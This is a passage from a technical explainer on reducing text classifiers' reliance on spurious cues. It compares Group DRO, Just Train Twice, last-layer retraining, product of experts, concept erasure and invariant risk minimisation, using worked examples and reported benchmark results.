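Once the model fits nearly every training example, the loss is close to zero in all groups, so minimizing the worst-group loss, as Group DRO does, differs little from minimizing the average loss. With early stopping, Group DRO raises worst-group accuracy by almost 12 points but lowers average accuracy by 1.4 points. A stronger penalty on large weights also made Group DRO effective in two image tasks but did not help BERT.

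The gain may not come from weaker reliance on negation, because Bell and colleagues' audit suggests that the worst group in MultiNLI is hard for other reasons. The method also protects against only the cues that the developer has listed.

### Using a first model's mistakes

*Just Train Twice* (2021) proposes a method, JTT, that works without group labels for the training data:

1. Train an ordinary classifier for a limited number of steps.
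2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a new classifier on a dataset that contains each of these examples λ times and every other example once.

Stopping the first classifier early matters because one that memorised the training data would make no mistakes to collect.

In the worked example with 90% agreement, the first classifier follows length and gets 100 of the 1,000 texts wrong. If λ is 9, those 100 texts count as 900, so length now agrees with the label half the time. The signal is still right 80% of the time, and the second classifier learns to follow it. If λ is too large, say 50, length agrees with the label only 15% of the time, and the second classifier learns the reversed cue.

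Just Train Twice (JTT) repeats the first classifier's mistakes in the training data for a second classifier, on the assumption that the cue misleads in most of those texts. If length agrees with the label only 70% of the time and the genuine signal agrees more often, the first classifier follows the signal, and its 200 mistakes are the texts in which the signal is wrong. Repeating these texts four times makes the signal uninformative, while length still agrees with the label 70% of the time. The second classifier therefore relies on length, although the first did not.

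Chew and colleagues point out that a developer needs some data in which the cue does not hold to choose λ and the number of steps. JTT also needs enough mistakes to learn from. Ravuru and Srivastava left it out of their CivilComments comparison because BERT got only about 3% of the examples wrong, which they considered too few. In their tests, BERT trained on MultiNLI was 75.4% accurate on SNLI with JTT and 80.1% with standard training.

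### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) takes a classifier trained in the standard way, freezes everything except the last layer, and refits that layer on a set in which all groups are equally large. The cue doesn't predict the label in this set, so the new weights should favour the signal. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) notes that DFR gives results similar to Group DRO without needing group labels for all the training data.

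DFR assumes that the frozen part of the model still represents the signal separately from the cue. Chew and colleagues tested this with their biased "book" and "movie" reviews, where fine-tuning had distorted the representations of both words, and with comments in which "people" always went with the toxic label. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on ordinary texts that contain a cue word:

| Training | Reviews | Comments |
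|---|---|---|
| Standard, on the biased data | 53.3% | 50.3% |
| DFR, with 5% of an unbiased set | 83.1% | 75.0% |
| DFR, with the whole unbiased set | 88.9% | 78.0% |
| Limited change to parameters, on the biased data | 91.3% | 80.9% |
| Standard, on the unbiased set | 95.6% | 82.2% |

Even with the whole unbiased set, DFR performed worse than a model trained on that set from the start. DFR retrains only the last layer, which can only recombine what the earlier layers compute, and part of the reliance on spurious cues came from those earlier layers.

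The fourth row shows an alternative that prevents this damage. Chew and colleagues added a penalty for moving the parameters θ away from their pretrained values θ⁰:

average loss + μ × Σ (θⱼ − θⱼ⁰)²

The penalty lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points on reviews with the same bias as the training data. Training requires no unbiased examples, but Chew and colleagues set μ to 15,000 after comparing accuracy on biased and unbiased reviews, so the result does not show how well the method would work for a developer with only biased data. The penalty also cannot remove a bias the model acquired in pretraining.

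### Training beside a model that sees only the cue

In a product of experts, the developer first trains a small model that sees only the cue. The main model then trains on the combined prediction:

p(y | x) ∝ p_main(y | x) × p_cue(y | x)

Multiplying the two models' probabilities amounts to adding their log-odds. In the worked example, the best combined prediction gives length a weight of 2.20 and the signal 1.39. The cue model already supplies the 2.20, so learning length would not improve the combined prediction, and the main model learns only the signal. After training, the developer discards the cue model.

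The method fails if the cue model learns more than the cue. If the cue model also learns to use the word "excellent", training no longer pushes the main model to learn that word, and discarding the cue model removes genuine evidence.

Using a cue model to adjust training can also fail if the cue is almost always right. Some versions of this method reduce the weight of examples that the cue model predicts confidently, for instance to 1 − p, where p is the probability the cue model assigns to the correct label. Suppose a cue is right in 99% of 20,000 training texts. The 19,800 texts in which it is right each get a weight of 0.01, and the 200 exceptions each get 0.99. Both sets have a total weight of 198, so the cue no longer predicts the label. But half of the remaining weight is on only 200 texts, which a large model can memorise.

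Reweighting can fail when surface features predict the training labels almost perfectly, as Voznyuk and Grabovoy found with their detectors of machine-written scientific text. On the arXiv abstracts, a model that saw only surface features gave the correct label a probability of about 0.99, so almost every training example received a weight near zero. On the SemEval-2024 abstracts, both RoBERTa and DeBERTa then gave every document the same label. Averaged over all ten collections, reweighting lowered RoBERTa's macro-F1 from 0.981 to 0.836 on the collection it was trained on and from 0.662 to 0.657 on the others. Erasing the formatting cues before training gave better scores in both cases.

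DeBERTa lost more on other collections, falling from 0.649 to 0.597. Its tokenizer removes line breaks, so reweighting discarded most of its training examples to suppress a cue that was already missing from its input. Reweighting helped RoBERTa slightly where the surface model's predictions were less certain. For example, when RoBERTa was trained on the GPABench2 computer science abstracts, reweighting raised its score on other collections from 0.733 to 0.748.

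### Erasing a direction

LEACE is a formula for removing a property from a model's activations without retraining the earlier layers. In the simplest case, the developer finds the direction v, a vector of length 1, that separates texts with the cue from texts without it. Each text's activations h then become

h′ = h − (v·h) v

so that texts no longer differ along v. A last layer that adds up weighted activations can then no longer use the cue, as long as the erased directions capture it.

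Erasing the cue's direction, v, also removes any other information that lies along it. Suppose the signal lies along (1, 0) and the cue along (0.6, 0.8). Erasing the cue reduces the signal to (0.64, −0.48), which has length 0.8, so the signal loses a fifth of its strength. Erasing more cues that overlap with the remaining signal weakens it further.

Erasing a cue can greatly reduce accuracy when the cue is useful evidence. Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions of the cues they had confirmed for BERT on MultiNLI, most of which involve word overlap or negation, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. On SNLI, BERT's accuracy fell from 80.1% to 62.6%, while RoBERTa's fell only from 84.3% to 82.3%. On CivilComments, LEACE raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 65.4%.

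### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) for developers who have data from several domains, or environments, but do not know which cues are spurious. It splits a classifier into a representation Φ, which turns a text into numbers, and a final classifier w. Let Rₑ be the average loss in environment e. The aim is to

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), on condition that w minimises Rₑ(w∘Φ) in every environment e

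The condition excludes any representation whose best weights differ between environments. Suppose length agrees with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, while the signal is right 80% of the time in both. As in the worked example, the best weight for length is 0.85 in the first environment and 2.20 in the second, so the condition holds only if Φ drops length. The best weight for the signal is 1.39 in both, so Φ can keep it.

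Finding such a representation directly is difficult because each candidate requires solving a separate training problem in every environment. Penalising the difference between the best weights does not work. If the network makes the length feature ten times larger, the best weights shrink to 0.085 and 0.22, and the difference almost disappears although the classifier still uses length. The difference grows if the network makes the feature ten times smaller, even though this is a step towards removing length.

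Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1. It fixes w at 1, so that Φ produces the final score, and tests whether multiplying all scores by a slightly different number would lower the loss in any environment:

minimise over Φ: Σₑ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × ‖∇_w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖², with the gradient taken at w = 1

If the gradient is zero in every environment, making the scores larger or smaller would not improve the results in any of them. The number λ sets how much weight this condition gets relative to accuracy.

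For a classifier that uses only length, with weight a, the gradient in an environment where length agrees with the label a share q of the time is

a × (c − q), where c = 1/(1 + e^(−a))

Here c is the classifier's confidence. Standard training on equal amounts of data from the two environments gives length a weight of 1.39 and produces a confidence of 80%. That is 10 points too high in one environment and 10 points too low in the other, so the gradients are 0.139 and −0.139. Their squares add up to 0.038, which makes the penalty 3.8 when λ = 100. Ignoring length would raise the total classification loss only from 1.00 to 1.39, so IRMv1 gives length almost no weight.

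If the signal is available too, only two weighted sums of the signal and length have a gradient of zero in both environments. One puts zero weight on both, and the other puts a weight of 1.39 on the signal and zero on length.

Minimising the loss in the worst environment would not make length uninformative. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the solution also fits some weighted average of the environments. If length agrees with the label in 70% of texts in one environment and 90% in another, it agrees in at least 70% of any mixture of the two, so it remains useful. Group DRO can make the cue uninformative only because its groups separate the texts in which the cue is right from those in which it is wrong.

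### When the invariance test fails

IRM cannot detect a spurious cue that is equally strong in all training environments. For example, a double space identifies human abstracts with about 99% accuracy in both M4 and SemEval-2024, so a classifier trained with these collections as environments would still use the cue.

It can also reject genuine evidence whose reliability varies. In Eisenstein's toy language, 90% of sentences with "delicious" are positive when 10% of sentences are negated, and 70% are positive when 30% are negated. A classifier that uses only single words would have to discard "delicious" for the same reason as length, but one that represents "wasn't delicious" as a unit could keep it.

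Differences in label frequency between environments cause a similar problem. Suppose half the texts are positive in one environment and 80% are positive in another. Even if the wording of each class stays the same, the best classifier for the second environment adds ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to every score, so no single classifier is best for both. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this by keeping the labels balanced.

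IRMv1, the practical version of invariant risk minimization, has further limits. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports that the guarantee for a linear classifier requires more environments than spurious correlations, and that even with enough environments, IRMv1 can fail if one of them has too little data. A flexible model can also reach a low IRMv1 loss without becoming invariant. *Learning Representations that Support Robust Transfer of Predictors* (2021) constructs a classifier that uses only invariant features on typical inputs but behaves like a conventionally trained classifier on unusual ones. Its IRMv1 loss is close to the best possible because unusual inputs are rare in training, though they may be common in a new domain.

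Memorisation weakens IRMv1, as it does Group DRO. When a model labels every training example correctly with near certainty, the gradient that IRMv1 penalises is close to zero in every environment, whatever cues the model uses.

### Nine reversals

Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRMv1 on three tasks: whether a book review is helpful, which of four topics a news article covers, and whether a film description is a thriller or a romance. For each task they created a cue in each of the three ways described earlier, which gave nine settings. In six, a program inserted the cue words. In the other three, the researchers selected texts so that an existing property, star rating or length, correlated with the label. The correlation between cue and label was stronger in one training environment than in the other, and it was completely reversed in the test set.

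IRM beat standard training on the reversed data in all nine settings, by 7 to 58 points, and lost 2 to 12 points in-distribution. Five settings show the range:

| Task and cue | Standard, in-distribution | IRM, in-distribution | Standard, reversed | IRM, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful reviews, words inserted to match the label | 81.4% | 75.8% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
| Film genre, description length | 79.4% | 71.6% | 20.9% | 70.1% |
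| News topic, inserted words linked by a common cause | 86.2% | 74.5% | 24.4% | 69.9% |
| News topic, article length | 92.6% | 88.1% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| Film genre, inserted words linked by a common cause | 74.0% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 69.1% |

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how likely a reversal is. Suppose a new domain either resembles the training data or reverses the cue completely. For the helpful-review classifier in the first row, IRM loses 5.6 points if the domain resembles the training data and gains 55.5 if the cue reverses, so it raises the average score if the chance of a reversal is above 9%. For news topics and article length, that chance would have to be above 36%.

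IRM's advantage over standard training was largest when the signal was weak. Grunenwald and colleagues tested this in the review task with inserted words that matched the label, raising the share of randomly changed training labels from 0 to 25%. On reversed data, standard training fell from 41.2% to 6.1%, while IRM stayed at about 67%. A larger difference between the two environments also tended to help IRM, though a small one was often enough for it to start suppressing the cue.

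The evidence is weaker for cues that share a common cause with the label. Grunenwald and colleagues state that IRM consistently beat standard training in their search for the best λ, but their detailed results for this route show standard training beating the best version of IRM in all twelve comparisons, by 1 to 3 points. The search averaged over several cue strengths, which may explain why its results differ from the main ones. Grunenwald and colleagues also chose λ = 100 by comparing accuracy on out-of-distribution data, which a developer would not have for an unknown domain. The choice mattered less for the other two routes, where most values of λ gave large gains.

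### Biographies and actors' names

Grunenwald and colleagues also tested a naturally occurring cue, gender, in a collection of 397,000 short biographies. Names and pronouns reveal a person's gender, which correlates with profession. The team formed ten pairs of professions, one mostly male and one mostly female in each. In the training data, the person's gender matched the profession's majority in 99% of the biographies from one environment and 80% from the other. The test set contained only people whose gender was in the minority for their profession.

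Standard training averaged 43.4% accuracy on the reversed data, and IRM averaged 78.8%. The gain was larger for the five pairs with the most similar biographies (from 28.3% to 72.3%) than for the five least similar pairs (from 58.4% to 85.3%). A classifier relies less on gender when vocabulary makes the professions easy to tell apart. For attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still below chance.

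The correlation occurs naturally, but the researchers set its strength and reversed it completely. They also changed a quarter of the training labels at random to make gender more useful, relative to vocabulary, for predicting the label. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how much an ordinary classifier would rely on gender.

With the actors' names that they inserted into film reviews, λ controls a trade-off, as these accuracies show:

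| Training | Name agrees | No inserted name | Name misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.0% | 75.9% | 57.4% |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 72.6% | 71.6% | 67.1% |

IRM raised accuracy by almost 10 points on reviews with a misleading name but lowered it by 4 on reviews without one. A single penalty can also remove reliance on one name while leaving or reversing it for another, which the averages hide. A misleading name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 14.8 points but raised it on positive ones by 5.1, so the classifier had begun to treat Adam Sandler, the "negative" actor, as a sign of a positive review. With λ = 75, his name had almost no effect on positive reviews, but Morgan Freeman's still lowered accuracy on negative ones by 12.4 points.

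In all these experiments, Grunenwald and colleagues froze a small language model, DistilBERT, and trained only the last layer. This makes the comparison between training objectives fair, but a last layer with 768 inputs has little capacity to memorise tens of thousands of texts. The results may therefore not carry over to full fine-tuning, where a model can memorise the training data.

### Why natural environments give weaker results

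IRM has done less well when researchers used existing sources as environments. Grunenwald and colleagues cite the WILDS benchmarks, where IRM had no consistent advantage over standard training. They also cite a 2021 study by Dranker, He and Belinkov, in which IRM had limited benefits when the genres of MultiNLI were the environments. It did better when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

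This difference probably arises because MultiNLI's cues come from crowdworkers' habits, which carried over from one genre to the next. The link between negation and contradiction may therefore hardly change between genres, in which case IRM would do little to remove it.

A developer can check this before training by measuring the cue separately in each source, as in the sign check. But a developer who can identify the cue well enough to measure it may also be able to use Group DRO or DFR. IRM's distinctive use is for cues the developer can't name, and in that case they have to assume, without checking, that the sources differ in the right way.

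### No method wins on both benchmarks

Ravuru and Srivastava compared several of these methods on HANS, where word overlap suggests the wrong label half the time, and on CivilComments, where the score is accuracy on the combination of label and identity that the classifier handles worst. They used the cues UNMASK found both to define the groups for DFR and to train the cue model for the product of experts. One version of the product of experts also gave extra weight to rare combinations of cue and label.

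| Method | HANS, BERT | CivilComments worst group, BERT | CivilComments worst group, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 52.4% | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Product of experts | 63.8% | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| Product of experts with group weights | 65.0% | 64.7% | 61.8% |
| DFR | No improvement | 71.8% | 72.1% |

The weighted product of experts gained 12.6 points on HANS but did worse than the plain version on CivilComments. Its lead over the plain version on HANS was only about 1 point, while each version's results varied by more than 4 points between training runs. Both versions stayed within 1.2 points of standard training on MultiNLI itself.

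DFR scored highest on CivilComments, at 71.8%, but lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points. Its inventors reported 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. In natural language inference, DFR lowered BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI by 3.4 points without improving its robustness. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this to the frozen layers, since a new last layer cannot supply grammatical information that the earlier layers do not represent clearly.

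DFR's lead on CivilComments also depends on the list of cues. When Ravuru and Srivastava replaced UNMASK's cues with a list of insults, BERT's worst-group accuracy fell to 64.8% under DFR, with large differences between runs, but rose to 69.3% under the product of experts.

Changing the pretrained model had a larger effect on HANS than any of the training methods. RoBERTa scored 74.5% with standard training, about 9 points more than the best result for BERT, and the weighted product of experts raised RoBERTa's score by another 4 points.
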